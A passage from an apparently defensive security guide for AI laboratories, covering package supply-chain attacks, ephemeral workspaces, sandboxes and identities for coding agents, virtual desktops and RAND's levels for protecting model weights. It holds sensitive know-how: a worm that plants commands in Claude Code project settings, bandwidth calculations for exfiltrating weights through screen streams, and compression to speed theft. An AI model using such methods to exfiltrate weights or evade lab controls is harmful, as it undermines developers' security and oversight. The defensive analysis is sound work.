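A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source, tools and settings gets a byte-for-byte identical file. Two parties can then build the package independently and compare hashes, which will differ if an attacker has tampered with one of the builds.

Many builds are not reproducible. A compiler may write the current time or a folder name into its output, or a different compiler version may arrange the instructions differently. Comparing the rebuilt package with the published one then produces false alarms, and someone has to work out which differences matter.

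A rough comparison can be enough to find an attack. The October LiteLLM release contained three files that were not in the real source: cook.pth, cook.py and sitecustomize.py. Comparing filenames would have revealed them without compiling anything. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), from the software company Mozilla.ai, recommends this simpler approach for critical packages, in which a reviewer downloads the wheel, unpacks it and compares it with the tagged source. LiteLLM made a similar comparison after the March attack and found that 20 earlier PyPI releases all matched their source.

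Comparing a package with its source can be complicated. Singh found that the tag for version 1.107.0 pointed to source code marked as version 1.108.0, while the published source archive matched a later commit except for edits to five files. Four of those files had a harmless extra line that also appeared in genuine releases. A strict comparison would have flagged those releases too, and a reviewer who saw the same harmless difference every week might stop looking carefully.

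### The xz backdoor

The xz backdoor shows why the starting point of a rebuild matters. xz is a set of compression tools included in almost every Linux system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning its maintainer's trust, gained the right to publish releases, and put a backdoor into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. On some systems the backdoor affected the SSH server, the program that accepts remote logins, and let anyone with a particular secret key run commands. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that SSH logins took about half a second longer than usual.

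Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor's code in the public repository, inside compressed files that looked like test data. The modified build script that unpacked this code and inserted it into the library was only in the release archive, so anyone who compiled xz from the repository got a clean library.

Debian and Fedora compile xz themselves, yet both distributed the backdoor in test versions of their systems because they built from the release archive, as distributions usually did. Python packages carry the same risk, since the source distribution on PyPI is also an archive that a publisher uploads, and it can differ from the repository. A laboratory that rebuilds packages should therefore start from a specific commit in the repository and compare the uploaded archive with it.

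A rebuild cannot detect malicious code in the repository itself. Jia Tan also added a stray full stop to a build file in the xz repository. It made a test program fail to compile, so one of xz's build methods silently left out a sandbox, a feature that limits what xz can do if someone attacks it. Anyone who rebuilt xz from the repository would have reproduced this sabotage exactly. To find it, a person or a capable AI model has to read the change and ask why the test fails.

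The October LiteLLM intruder could also have committed malicious code to the company's real repositories, because the owner's stolen token gave full access to them. Rebuilding the package from source would not have caught it, though more people would have had a chance to notice the commit.

### Why GPU libraries are hard to rebuild

Most small Python packages contain only Python files, and building one takes seconds. PyTorch and vLLM also contain large amounts of compiled code. Much of it runs on the GPU, and the compiler has to produce separate versions for different GPU generations. A full build can take hours on a powerful machine.

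A compiled library may need a separate build for each combination of Python version, CUDA version (CUDA is NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs) and processor type. With two versions of Python and two of CUDA, a laboratory would need four builds of every release for each type of processor. If a build fails, an engineer has to find out which compiler or library version the project's developers used.

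Some of the code can't be rebuilt. PyTorch relies on NVIDIA libraries such as cuDNN, which speeds up common neural-network operations, and NVIDIA distributes these only in compiled form. A laboratory that rebuilt everything else would still run a large amount of code whose source it couldn't inspect.

Researchers may also object because a rebuild with different compiler settings can run more slowly or produce slightly different numerical results. A team in the middle of a long series of experiments would have to test the rebuilt library before trusting comparisons with earlier runs. That testing uses GPU time as well as staff time.

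### What each method costs

For a rough comparison, suppose the notional laboratory has approved 1,000 packages, that each has one new release a month, and that 50 contain large amounts of GPU code. The rates below are assumptions, and a real laboratory should replace them with its own measurements.

For attestations, suppose 2 per cent of releases fail the rule and a person needs 15 minutes to resolve each one.

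1,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 hours = 5 staff hours a month

Suppose an ordinary package takes five minutes to rebuild, while a GPU library takes two hours for each of four combinations. Suppose also that one release in 20 needs two hours of an engineer's time because the build fails or the comparison raises an alarm.

950 × 5 minutes ≈ 79 machine hours a month

50 × 4 × 2 hours = 400 machine hours a month

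1,000 × 0.05 × 2 hours = 100 staff hours a month

On these assumptions, rebuilding takes 20 times as much staff time. The GPU libraries make up 5 per cent of the packages but use more than 80 per cent of the machine time. Attestations need little storage, since Woodruff and colleagues estimate that each takes up about 5.3 kilobytes.

| | Origin rule | Rebuild from the official repository |
|---|---|---|
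| Staff time a month | 5 hours | 100 hours |
| Machine time a month | Negligible | About 480 hours |
| Ultralytics, the two versions published with a token | Probably held back | Stopped |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Admitted | Stopped |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Admitted, unless the mirror checks for failed runs | Stopped |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Probably admitted | Stopped |
| xz trigger in the release archive | Admitted, with no earlier attestation to compare | Stopped |
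| Malicious commit in the real repository | Admitted | Admitted |

The origin rule is easy enough to apply to every package, and it will become more useful as more projects publish attestations. It does not justify shortening the release delay, because valid attestations accompanied one of the worst attacks of 2026.

Rebuilding makes the most sense for machines that can read unreleased weights. These machines need fewer packages than a researcher's workspace and can wait longer for new versions. The laboratory could rebuild the ordinary packages they use and keep the official files for GPU libraries, with recorded hashes and a longer delay. For other machines, the mirror could automatically compare each new wheel's file list with the project's repository.

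Rebuilding a package also runs the project's build scripts, which may be malicious. The build machines therefore need to be separate from researchers' workspaces, hold no credentials for other systems and start from a clean image for every package. Otherwise an attacker who compromised one build could alter the packages the laboratory compiles next, as happened to TanStack through its shared cache.

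## Giving researchers workspaces that are rebuilt each session

If a malicious package gets past the mirror, an ephemeral workspace limits how long it can run, because the machine is deleted when the session ends. Rebuilding therefore counters persistence, the fourth step of the intrusion chain, but only if nothing the researcher keeps between sessions lets the attacker back in. It does not stop the attacker from using keys copied in the first few minutes.

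### From request to destruction

Google Cloud's *Cloud Workstations architecture* describes the life of a workspace in one current product.

1. An administrator prepares a base image, which contains the editor and the usual tools, and a template that sets the size of the machine.
2. A researcher requests a workspace. The service creates a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and downloads the base image onto it.
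3. The service attaches a disk for the researcher's home directory, creating the disk if this is the first session.
4. The base image starts as a container inside the virtual machine.
5. The researcher connects through a gateway, which forwards traffic to the right machine after a check of the login.
6. When the session ends or a time limit passes, the service deletes the virtual machine and keeps the home disk for next time.

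The workspace also needs a credential to download packages and read datasets. The safest kind is a token that the platform issues when the workspace starts and that expires within about an hour. Researchers then have no reason to save a permanent key in their home directory.

Google creates a separate virtual machine for each workspace. Uber's *Devpod* (2022), an account of the transport company's remote workspaces, describes a cheaper arrangement in which several containers share one large virtual machine. These containers also share the core of the machine's operating system, so an attacker who found a flaw there could move from one workspace into another. For this reason, an AI developer should pay for separate machines.

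Creating a machine and downloading a large image can take minutes, so Google lets administrators keep a pool of machines ready. The service replaces unused machines every 12 hours, and until then they keep the image they started with. If the notional laboratory fixes a dangerous flaw in its base image, a researcher could still receive an unfixed machine almost 12 hours later and work on it for eight hours, so the flaw could remain in use for nearly 20 hours. For an urgent fix, the administrator has to empty the pool and end the open sessions.

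The editor often runs on the researcher's laptop and opens files on the workspace over SSH, so source code reaches the laptop. Screen-only access would prevent this. Some researchers also use SSH agent forwarding, which lets programs in the workspace log in to other machines with the laptop's keys. The base image should disable it, because a malicious package in the workspace could use those keys too.

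### Stopping a workspace without destroying it

Many products keep more between sessions than the word "ephemeral" suggests. A GitHub Codespaces workspace stops after 30 minutes without activity, but GitHub keeps its disk until the workspace has gone unused for 30 days. GitHub's *Understanding the codespace lifecycle* also describes a "rebuild", which clears changes outside the folder that holds the project's code. A Python environment inside that folder survives the rebuild, along with anything an attacker has added to it.

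Coder is software for creating workspaces on a company's own infrastructure. According to Coder's *Resource persistence*, everything in a workspace persists by default, and administrators use a template to specify what to destroy. A common template keeps only the home directory.

| System | What remains after a session stops | How to start clean every time |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Workstations | The home directory, if the administrator has set up a disk for it | Leave out the home disk |
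| GitHub Codespaces | The saved state of the workspace, for 30 days by default | Set the retention period to zero |
| Coder | Everything, unless the template says otherwise | Use a template that keeps nothing after a stop |

The strictest settings can destroy work. GitHub's *Configuring automatic deletion of your codespaces* warns that, with a retention period of zero, GitHub deletes a codespace as soon as it stops or times out. A researcher who took a long lunch without saving the morning's changes to the project's repository would lose them.

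### What has to survive

To continue their work in a workspace that is rebuilt each session, researchers need at least six kinds of material from earlier sessions, and an attacker can hide malicious content in each.

| Material | Why the researcher needs it | How an attacker can return through it |
|---|---|---|
| Home directory | Settings, command history and unfinished work | Commands in the files that a terminal runs when it opens |
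| Python environments | Reinstalling takes time and can change results | A startup file or an altered library |
| Caches | Faster installation and compilation | A malicious package that the installer finds in the cache and reuses |
| Notebooks | Experiments and their results | An extra line in one of many cells, which runs when the researcher repeats the experiment |
| Git repositories | Code and its history | Project settings or Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically) |
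| Checkpoints, the saved states of a model in training | Resuming an interrupted run | Code that runs when a program loads the file |

The home directory is the most serious problem because it often contains several of the others. When pip lacks permission to write to the system's package folder, it installs packages in the user's home directory instead. If a researcher had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 that way in a workspace with a persistent home disk, the next day's new virtual machine would have run the malware's startup file as soon as Python started.

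To detect this, MITRE ATT&CK suggests looking for new startup files followed by unexpected Python processes or outgoing connections. This is easier in a managed workspace than on a laptop because the security team knows which startup files the base image contains, so any other is worth investigating.

Recent malware also hides in the settings of programming tools. In May 2026, the worm that had spread through TanStack added a command to the project settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that ran the malware at the start of every agent session. It also added a task that the editor VS Code runs when someone opens the project folder. According to Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, both then searched the disk for more projects to infect. Securonix, a security company, points out that such files vanish when a build machine resets. The same would happen in a workspace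 that kept nothing between sessions.

In August an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a JavaScript storage library, and released a later version of the worm, which committed five files to every branch it could reach, according to WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026). A new workspace that downloads an infected branch gets the malicious settings from Git, even if the platform completely wiped the old disk. The base image can reduce the risk by turning off tasks that start when a folder opens and, where the coding agent allows it, commands that come from project settings.

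Checkpoints are easier to make safe because researchers can save them with safetensors, a format that stores only the numbers and their labels. PyTorch has traditionally used pickle, a Python format that can contain executable code. A checkpoint of an unreleased model is a copy of its weights, so it belongs on the cluster's protected storage rather than a workspace disk.

### Deciding what to keep

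Wiping everything between sessions is the simplest rule, and it suits a short test of unfamiliar code. As an everyday rule, it would lead researchers who lose work to keep copies elsewhere.

A laboratory could instead keep only code that a second person has reviewed. This would catch most crude additions, such as a new settings file that starts a program. But much research code is written for short experiments and no colleague needs to read it, and reviewers who had to approve every scratch notebook would soon stop reading carefully. Review makes more sense for shared branches and for any code that runs on machines with access to model weights.

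Python environments need neither treatment, because the workspace can rebuild them from a lock file, a text file that lists the exact version and hash of every package. At the start of a session, the installer reads the file and fetches those packages from the internal mirror. Altered libraries and added startup files disappear with the old environment. But if the lock file already lists a malicious version, the installer will reinstall it each session, so the mirror has to block versions that PyPI has quarantined. Malware could also edit the lock file, so a reviewer should approve changes to it.

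Without lock files, rebuilding can make infection more likely. The earlier estimate of about 21 infected environments in the March LiteLLM attack was based on one fetch per researcher per day, spread evenly over 24 hours. A workspace that installs the newest packages whenever it starts makes that daily fetch unavoidable, and because people start work at similar times, the fetches cluster. If all 200 sessions began during the 152 minutes when the malicious versions were available, all 200 would be infected, unless the mirror applied a release delay.

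A workable compromise treats each kind of material differently.

- The workspace rebuilds Python environments from reviewed lock files.
- Git restores a researcher's own branches and notebooks without review, and the base image blocks automatic commands from project settings.
- A trusted build service fills the shared caches, and workspaces can only read them. Otherwise a poisoned cache could infect clean machines, as it did at TanStack.
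- The home directory starts empty except for a short list of personal settings, which the platform checks before restoring.

This still leaves a gap in the second item, because a malicious line in an unreviewed notebook will survive the rebuild and run when the researcher next executes its cell.

### How long the attacker keeps the machine

Suppose a session lasts T hours and the compromise happens at a random moment. If it happens t hours after the start, the attacker has T − t hours left, which averages T/2. The chance that the attacker has at least m hours left is 1 − m/T.

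| Session length | Average time with the machine | Chance of at least 2 minutes | Chance of at least 72 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 98% | 40% |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 99.6% | 85% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 99.9% | 95% |

No practical session is short enough to stop a program from copying keys and sending them away, which takes well under two minutes. StepSecurity, a security company, found that the malware in the Axios hijack of March 2026 contacted the attacker's server within two seconds of the installation command.

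The 72-minute figure comes from a review of more than 750 incidents in 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* says attackers needed this long to get data out, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. The review covered many kinds of incidents, so the figure is only a rough guide to package attacks. Even so, an attacker working at that speed would usually have enough time in a workspace that lasts a working day, but would more often than not run out of time in one that lasts two hours.

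The formula is probably too optimistic for research work. Researchers tend to install packages early in a session, so the attacker's time is closer to T than to T/2.

T also has to be a hard limit. In Google's product, every incoming network request resets the idle timer, and the standard images include a script that keeps a workspace awake during long jobs. Malware could run the same script. Google provides a separate limit on total running time, and its documentation, as Pulumi reproduces it, recommends shutting workspaces down every day. Overnight training therefore has to run as a job on the GPU cluster, with its own identity, so the researcher doesn't have to keep a workspace open.

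#### Why the credentials have to expire

An attacker who has copied a permanent key can keep using it after the workspace is deleted. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) reports that attackers tested some of the credentials from this year's package hijacks within hours, while access tokens stolen in May were used in new intrusions weeks later, apparently by different groups. Deleting the infected machines in the meantime would not have prevented those later intrusions, but the tokens would have been useless by then if they had expired the same day.

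Expiry alone is not enough either, because malware that is still running can request a new token whenever the old one runs out. The October LiteLLM malware left a background process that could have done this. Destroying the workspace removes the process, and expiry then disables the last token it obtained. If tokens last L hours, the attacker's access ends on average no more than T/2 + L hours after the compromise. With an eight-hour session and one-hour tokens, that is

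8 ÷ 2 + 1 = 5 hours.

LiteLLM's own leaked key, by comparison, still worked after 136 days.

The five-hour limit holds only if the workspace's identity cannot create other credentials. After Nx, a tool for managing code, was hijacked in August 2025, a group used stolen keys to enter a company's GitHub account, obtained cloud keys through the company's build system and then issued itself temporary tokens. The group controlled the company's whole Amazon cloud environment within 72 hours, according to SC Media's *Nx npm supply chain hack weaponized to breach cloud environment*. Temporary tokens gave no protection because the intruders could make more. A workspace token should let its holder read packages and submit jobs, but not create accounts, keys or new permissions.

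Rebuilding a workspace also destroys evidence that investigators may need after an attack. OpenAI, for example, brought in an outside forensics firm after the TanStack malware reached two of its employees' devices. The platform should send its logs to separate storage as they arrive. When an alert concerns a workspace, the platform should cut its connections and save a copy of its disk before deleting the workspace.

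### Companies that have moved

Uber and the payments company Stripe have published the most detail about moving programmers' work off their laptops. Ramp, a financial software company, has described a similar system for coding agents.

| System | Date of the account | Time to start | Use | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's Devpods | December 2022 | 2 to 3 minutes | Over 60% of software engineers | The engineer's files and settings |
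| Ramp's Inspect | 2026 | A few seconds | Sessions for coding agents | A snapshot of the code, at most 30 minutes old |
| Stripe's devboxes | February 2026 | 10 seconds | Most human-written code, and over 1,300 agent-written changes a week | A recent copy of the main code, with prepared caches |
| Uber's DevPods for agents | 2026 | Seconds | Long-running and parallel agent tasks | Prepared copies of the code and search indexes |

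Uber adopted managed workspaces, called Devpods, mainly for speed. It had combined its code into a few very large repositories, and setting up a project away from the office could take hours. Devpods, with up to 48 processor cores each, completed long builds 2.5 times as fast as laptops on average. Uber lists security third among their advantages, after performance and easy setup, and describes adoption as organic. This is encouraging for an AI developer because it suggests that people will choose a managed workspace if it is faster than their own machine.

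Uber's Devpods in 2022 were persistent workspaces that kept each engineer's disk. Uber updated them overnight by default, but engineers could turn updates off. An attacker who compromised such a workspace could have stayed for months. Uber wanted to offer short-lived Devpods for single tasks once it could create one in under three seconds. By 2026 it was keeping prepared environments in reserve, and Medisetty and Huda said in *Agentic SDLC at Uber* (2026) that agents could start work within seconds.

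Stripe's system is closer to the design in this section. According to Stripe's *Minions*, many engineers use one devbox per task and may have half a dozen running at once. Stripe reaches its 10-second target by preparing a pool of machines in advance, with the code copied and the caches filled. Ramp's sandboxes run on infrastructure from the cloud company Modal and start each session from a fresh snapshot, according to Modal's *Running background agents in production*.

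Fast starts matter for security because they remove the main reason to keep an old workspace. However, these companies mostly write web services and payment software. A research environment with PyTorch and the GPU libraries is much larger, so a laboratory should time its own image before promising 10-second starts. The accounts include no measurements of how many intrusions the workspaces prevented.

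### Separate workspaces for coding agents

An agent that runs in a researcher's workspace can use all the researcher's credentials, and a malicious package it installs may go unnoticed until the session ends. Stripe gives its agents, which it calls minions, their own devboxes, partly to keep them away from engineers' personal credentials. Those devboxes have limited network access and can't reach customer data or production systems. Stripe reasons that a mistake can damage only one devbox, so it lets the agents run any command without asking for permission. People review the agents' code before it is merged into the main codebase.

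Separate workspaces can also be much shorter-lived. If an agent's task takes 30 minutes and its workspace then disappears, an attacker keeps the machine for 15 minutes on average, compared with four hours in a researcher's eight-hour session. But the number of fresh installations rises. Suppose each of the notional laboratory's 200 researchers starts five agent tasks a day, spread over 24 hours, and every new workspace installs the newest LiteLLM. During the 152-minute attack in March, the expected number of infected workspaces would have been

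200 × 5 × 152 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 106.

That is five times the earlier estimate for the researchers alone, and 15 minutes is plenty of time to steal a key. Agents need lock files and the mirror's release delay even more than people do.

The cloud company Upstash warns that a snapshot of one of its agent workspaces includes the agent's API key settings, which every copy inherits, so its staff treat snapshots like credentials and delete old ones. A laboratory should make snapshots only from the base image and reviewed code, because a malicious package in a workspace that an agent has already used could be copied into every later task.

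#### An identity for each agent

An agent with its own workspace still needs permission to read code and submit changes. If it borrows the researcher's login, the security team can't tell from the logs which of them acted, and can't block the agent without also locking out the researcher. In October, an intruder at LiteLLM exploited a borrowed login of this kind.

*Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes how Uber gives agents separate identities. For example, an engineer might ask one agent to investigate an alarm, and that agent might pass part of the work to a second.

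1. The first agent proves which machine it is running on and asks a central service for a token.
2. The service checks a register to confirm that this agent belongs on that machine.
3. It issues a token that lasts a few minutes and works only for contacting the second agent. The token names the engineer and the first agent.
4. The second agent exchanges this for a token of its own, which adds its name to the chain and works only at the next destination.

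The last system in the chain can therefore identify who started the request and which agents handled it, and can block an action that either the person or the agent isn't allowed to take. The delay is negligible, since 99 per cent of token requests take less than 40 milliseconds. Thousands of Uber's internal agents use the token system.

Malware inside an agent's workspace could still request tokens in the agent's name, because it would be running on the registered machine. Short token lifetimes limit what it can do after the workspace is deleted. Until then, it could do anything the agent is allowed to do, so each agent should have only the permissions its task requires.

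Uber has instead broadened access to code with its newer "mega DevPod", which puts all the company's repositories in one environment because agents increasingly work across several of them. This is convenient for a feature that touches both an app and its server, but a single compromised workspace then exposes every repository. An AI developer's source code contains its training techniques, so an agent fixing a broken test there should receive only the repository that contains the test.

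## Keeping model weights behind a virtual desktop

A virtual desktop runs the editor on a server with the rest of the workspace, so the laptop receives only images of the screen. If the editor runs on the laptop, source code can still end up there even when the workspace is rebuilt every session. A laboratory can put virtual desktops on the same closed network as its model weights.

### What reaches the laptop

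The researcher logs in to a gateway, which is usually the only machine in the system that accepts outside connections. The gateway connects the researcher's laptop to a desktop on an internal server. The server draws the screen and sends a compressed image to the laptop, which sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. Code, datasets, credentials and the programs that use them stay on the server.

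A remote shell lets the researcher type commands to the server over SSH. The same login normally also lets the user copy files, so someone with a stolen key could start downloading a terabyte with one command. The shell carries this risk even though it looks similar to a virtual desktop, with only text appearing on the laptop. A remote editor carries it too because it relies on the same access.

### Settings that let files out

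Remote-desktop products also serve ordinary offices, where people expect to print and to move files between machines. Printing and file transfer both let data leave the virtual desktop other than as an image on the user's screen.

| Feature | What it allows | Setting for a desktop near the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clipboard | Copying text, and in some products whole files, to the laptop | Off, at least in the outward direction |
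| File transfer and shared drives | Saving a file from the desktop straight to the laptop's disk | Off |
| Printing | Turning any document into paper or a PDF on the laptop | Off |
| USB devices | Using a memory stick in the laptop as if it were plugged into the server | Off, except for login keys |
| Export folder | Releasing finished results | Researchers submit files and someone else releases them |

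The Alan Turing Institute's *Security evaluation checklist* describes how the institute tests these settings in its Data Safe Haven. A tester tries to log in over SSH, paste text into and out of the desktop, and open three websites from it, and every attempt has to fail. Pasting between two desktops in the same environment should work, so researchers can move text within it. The tester also confirms that the remote-desktop server is the only machine in the environment with a public internet address. An AI developer should repeat such tests after every update, since one setting returning to its default would be enough to let files out.

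Disabling the clipboard in both directions irritates researchers, who can't paste an error message into a search engine on the laptop or a code example into the virtual desktop. Allowing plain text in but not out would be a reasonable concession, because malware on the laptop could already type the same text into the desktop.

To export files, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute can write them to an output folder, but only a system manager can download from it. A system manager may not be able to judge whether a graph reveals a training technique, so an AI developer could have a researcher from another team approve each export before the manager transfers it.

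### Sending a terabyte through the screen

If all these settings hold, the screen images are the only data that leave. Suppose the network limits them to 5 megabits a second. The notional laboratory's one-terabyte model would then take at least 18.5 days to steal:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 = 8,000,000,000,000 bits

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 5,000,000 bits a second = 1,600,000 seconds

1,600,000 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 18.5 days

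The attacker would need one program on the virtual desktop to display the file as rapidly changing patterns of coloured squares, and another on the laptop to record the patterns and turn them back into data. The real rate would be lower than 5 megabits a second because screen compression blurs fine detail. A researcher using the laptop would also notice the flicker.

The bound depends on three further assumptions, and each can fail.

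- The attacker controls one session. If malware reached all 200 researchers' desktops and each sent a different part of the model, the transfer would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes.
- The attacker needs the full terabyte. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller, because a copy with only 4 bits per weight still performs decently and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. That cuts 18.5 days to about 44 hours. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also treats compression as a way to make theft easier, and recommends strict upload limits.
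- Something enforces the 5 megabits. A desktop that shows video can use several times as much if the network allows it.

An attacker who used 200 sessions and shrank the weights tenfold could steal them in about 13 minutes. The limit therefore has to cover the combined traffic of all desktops, so the network's outbound controls have to enforce it.

Like any limit on volume, the bound does not protect small secrets. The same stream could carry a 10-kilobyte description of a training technique (80,000 bits) in 0.016 seconds and a 100-megabyte code repository in 160 seconds.

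The attacker may not need software either, since a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give away an algorithmic idea, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They set out five levels of protection for such ideas and, from the third level up, call for controls on screen capture and a ban on removable storage. Blocking screenshots doesn't stop someone from photographing the monitor with a phone. For its more sensitive projects, the Alan Turing Institute refuses connections from home, even on a managed laptop with the right password, and uses desk partitions or screen adaptations where others might read the display.

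### How health and government researchers release results

Hospitals and statistics offices have used this arrangement much longer than AI developers have. Arenas and colleagues describe several examples that were already running in 2019. Swansea University's UK Secure eResearch Platform supplies the virtual desktops for a large collection of dementia data. Scotland's health service has a network of "safe havens" that trusted researchers can enter remotely. The UK Data Service's Secure Lab blocks all downloads and accepts connections only from within the UK. France and Germany have similar services for official data.

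These services show that researchers can do serious statistical work through a virtual desktop for years. They are weaker evidence that this setup can stop determined attackers, because many of their procedures are meant to keep honest researchers from identifying someone by accident.

Researchers still have to publish, so staff check each result before it leaves. The details vary, but a typical check of a statistical table goes like this:

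1. The researcher submits the table with a note that explains what it shows and how many people each figure covers.
2. A trained checker from outside the project looks for small groups. A common rule of thumb is that every figure should cover at least ten people.
3. The checker compares the table with earlier releases. If last month's table gave the average income of 47 people in a village and the new one covers 46 of the same people, a reader can work out the missing person's income by subtraction.
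4. The checker releases the table or asks the researcher to merge some categories.

Arenas and colleagues propose that everyone involved reclassify an output before it moves to a less protected environment, with an independent referee helping to decide how sensitive it is. A new classification is needed because results can be more sensitive than the data behind them. For example, an analysis of public social media posts might suggest who has an undiagnosed neurological condition. Similarly, in AI research, a chart comparing 30 training runs may reveal which technique works best even if no single run does.

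Checking machine-learning results is harder. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, had published recommendations for tables and standard statistical models, but in 2019 Arenas and colleagues knew of none for more complex methods. In 2022 a British project called GRAIMATTER proposed rules for releasing trained models from such environments. These rules matter because a model can memorise records from its training data. An AI developer's checkpoints should never go through the ordinary export folder.

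Most other exports from AI research are small, such as a table of scores, a graph or a code change. The laboratory can require researchers to export graphs as columns of numbers, rounded to three digits, and redraw them outside the workspace. This leaves much less room for hidden data than an image file does. A checker would still probably miss a short message encoded in the numbers, so output checking works better against bulk theft and honest mistakes than against a skilled insider.

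### Attacks through an open session

A virtual desktop keeps files off an infected laptop, but malware on the laptop can still send keystrokes and mouse clicks to the desktop. For example, it could use a session that a researcher logged into properly and left open during lunch.

1. Malware on the laptop sees the open session and starts sending keystrokes and mouse movements, which the server can't distinguish from the researcher's own.
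2. It opens a terminal on the desktop and types in a short program.
3. The program runs with the researcher's permissions. It can search the source code, submit jobs to the cluster or put files in the export folder.
4. The malware reads the results from the screen.

A second login factor at the start of the session doesn't help, because the researcher has already supplied it. RAND asks for a hardware key, from its second security level up, at every sensitive interaction, or at least whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last use. That would stop the lunchtime attack, but malware could wait until the researcher touched the key for a legitimate reason. Approval by a second person, on a different machine, is harder to get around. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to model weights. Checks on the laptop's security can reduce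 the chance of an infection.

The gateway is also a target, because it is exposed to the internet and handles everyone's sessions. In October 2023 Citrix released a fix for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in its gateways that let attackers copy session tokens from memory. With a token, they could take over a session without a password or second factor. Attackers had been using the flaw since August, so even a company that installed the fix on the first day might already have lost tokens. Stolen tokens kept working after the fix until an administrator ended the open sessions.

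An attack can also come from the desktop side. The Data Safe Haven's gateway uses Apache Guacamole, an open-source product that displays the desktop in a web browser. In 2020 the security company Check Point showed that a compromised desktop could attack a Guacamole gateway when a user connected, and from there control other users' sessions. Guacamole's developers have since fixed those flaws, but this kind of attack is a particular concern for AI developers because their desktops run new packages every day, and a malicious package on one desktop could give an attacker access to all the others.

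A laboratory should give the desktops near its weights their own gateway, accept connections only from known addresses, and end every session at least once a day. The gateway should have no route to the storage that holds the weights.

### RAND's five levels

The five security levels in RAND's 2024 report describe which attackers a system can probably withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

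| Level | Attackers | Where and how the developer keeps weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Mainly in cloud data centres, with access controls and a log |
| 2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks | Only on servers, with monitoring of copies |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | In a few central places, behind interfaces that make copying difficult |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | On physically separate machines, with hardware limits on output |
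| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | On a completely isolated network, except for production use |

Some developers have been slow to meet even the second level's storage rule. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI after RAND's report, said weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. A virtual desktop makes the rule easier to follow because researchers no longer have a reason to download the files.

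A virtual desktop alone does not meet RAND's third level. A researcher who can open the weight files from the desktop has direct read access, which RAND rules out at this level even for authorised users. RAND suggests three kinds of interface instead.

- Reviewed functions. Researchers can call only programs that the security team has judged hard to abuse, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer.
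- Capped output. Researchers can run any code next to the weights, but the server returns very little, for example 400 kilobytes an hour.
- An isolated room. Researchers work freely on machines with no outside connection, and nobody carries electronic devices in or out.

For the second option, RAND suggests a total output of less than 1 per cent of the weights' size a year, which is 10 gigabytes for the notional laboratory. A screen stream of 5 megabits a second could carry that much in under four and a half hours. It is safer to give the desktop no access to the weight files and have it send requests to one of these interfaces.

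RAND considered the fifth level unachievable in 2024. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe how developers could reach it by 2028 or 2029. They would divide the developer's isolated network into an inner weight enclave, which holds the models and everything that needs direct access to them, and an outer part for ordinary research. They would ban interactive coding inside the enclave, so all code would have to pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before running there. As an additional safeguard, they would physically limit outgoing data, on the assumption that the models are much larger than the results researchers need.

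Under this draft, a researcher's desktop would belong in the outer network, which would itself have no internet connection. Researchers would use it from physically secured offices, not from home. Few laboratories could adopt all of this today, but any laboratory can separate the place where researchers experiment from a smaller one where only reviewed code runs.

### Which research needs the weights

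Thiergart and colleagues list training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model) as work that needs direct access to weights. Although the programs that do this work need that access, the people who run them often don't need it themselves.

| Task | What the researcher needs | Suitable access |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model's behaviour | Its answers to prompts | A text interface |
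| Trying out a new training method | Small models made for the purpose | None to the protected weights |
| Making the code run faster | A model of the right size and shape | Random numbers in place of the weights, for most tests |
| Fine-tuning | A changed model and measurements of its quality | A reviewed job that saves the new weights in protected storage |
| Interpretability | The model's internal activity, and sometimes its weights | Reviewed tools, with capped output or an isolated room for the rest |
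| Setting up a new data centre | A complete copy in the right place | A transfer that several people approve, including a senior executive |

For fine-tuning, RAND suggests that researchers could supply inputs and corrections to the model through two narrow functions without seeing the weights. The reviewers have to check such functions carefully, because one that returns any single weight on request would let someone collect them all by calling it repeatedly. An engineer could also extract the weights through a tool that runs the model with any loss function (the formula that scores its output in training) and returns the result.

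Interpretability research is the hardest case. RAND notes that popular software for this work gives users full access to the weights. Researchers also explore by running a few lines of code, looking at the result and changing the next line, and requiring a signature on all code would make this very slow. They can develop a method on a small or openly released model and submit it for review once it works.

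The analysis then has to run beside the weights, because a model's internal activity is bulky. Suppose the notional laboratory's model has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 numbers of two bytes for every token:

100 × 16,000 × 2 bytes = 3.2 megabytes a token

At 400 kilobytes an hour, exporting a model's activity for one token would take eight hours, but a summary of which parts of the model responded to a thousand prompts might fit in a few kilobytes.

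For its third level, RAND suggests giving at most 100 people capped-output access, at most 50 access to an isolated room, and at most 20 the ability to copy the weights. These limits would hardly constrain a laboratory of 200 researchers, since half of them could have capped-output access. Most of the tasks in the table require less access than that, so the laboratory should base each permission on the task and let it expire when the project ends.

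## Restricting outbound connections and approving downloads

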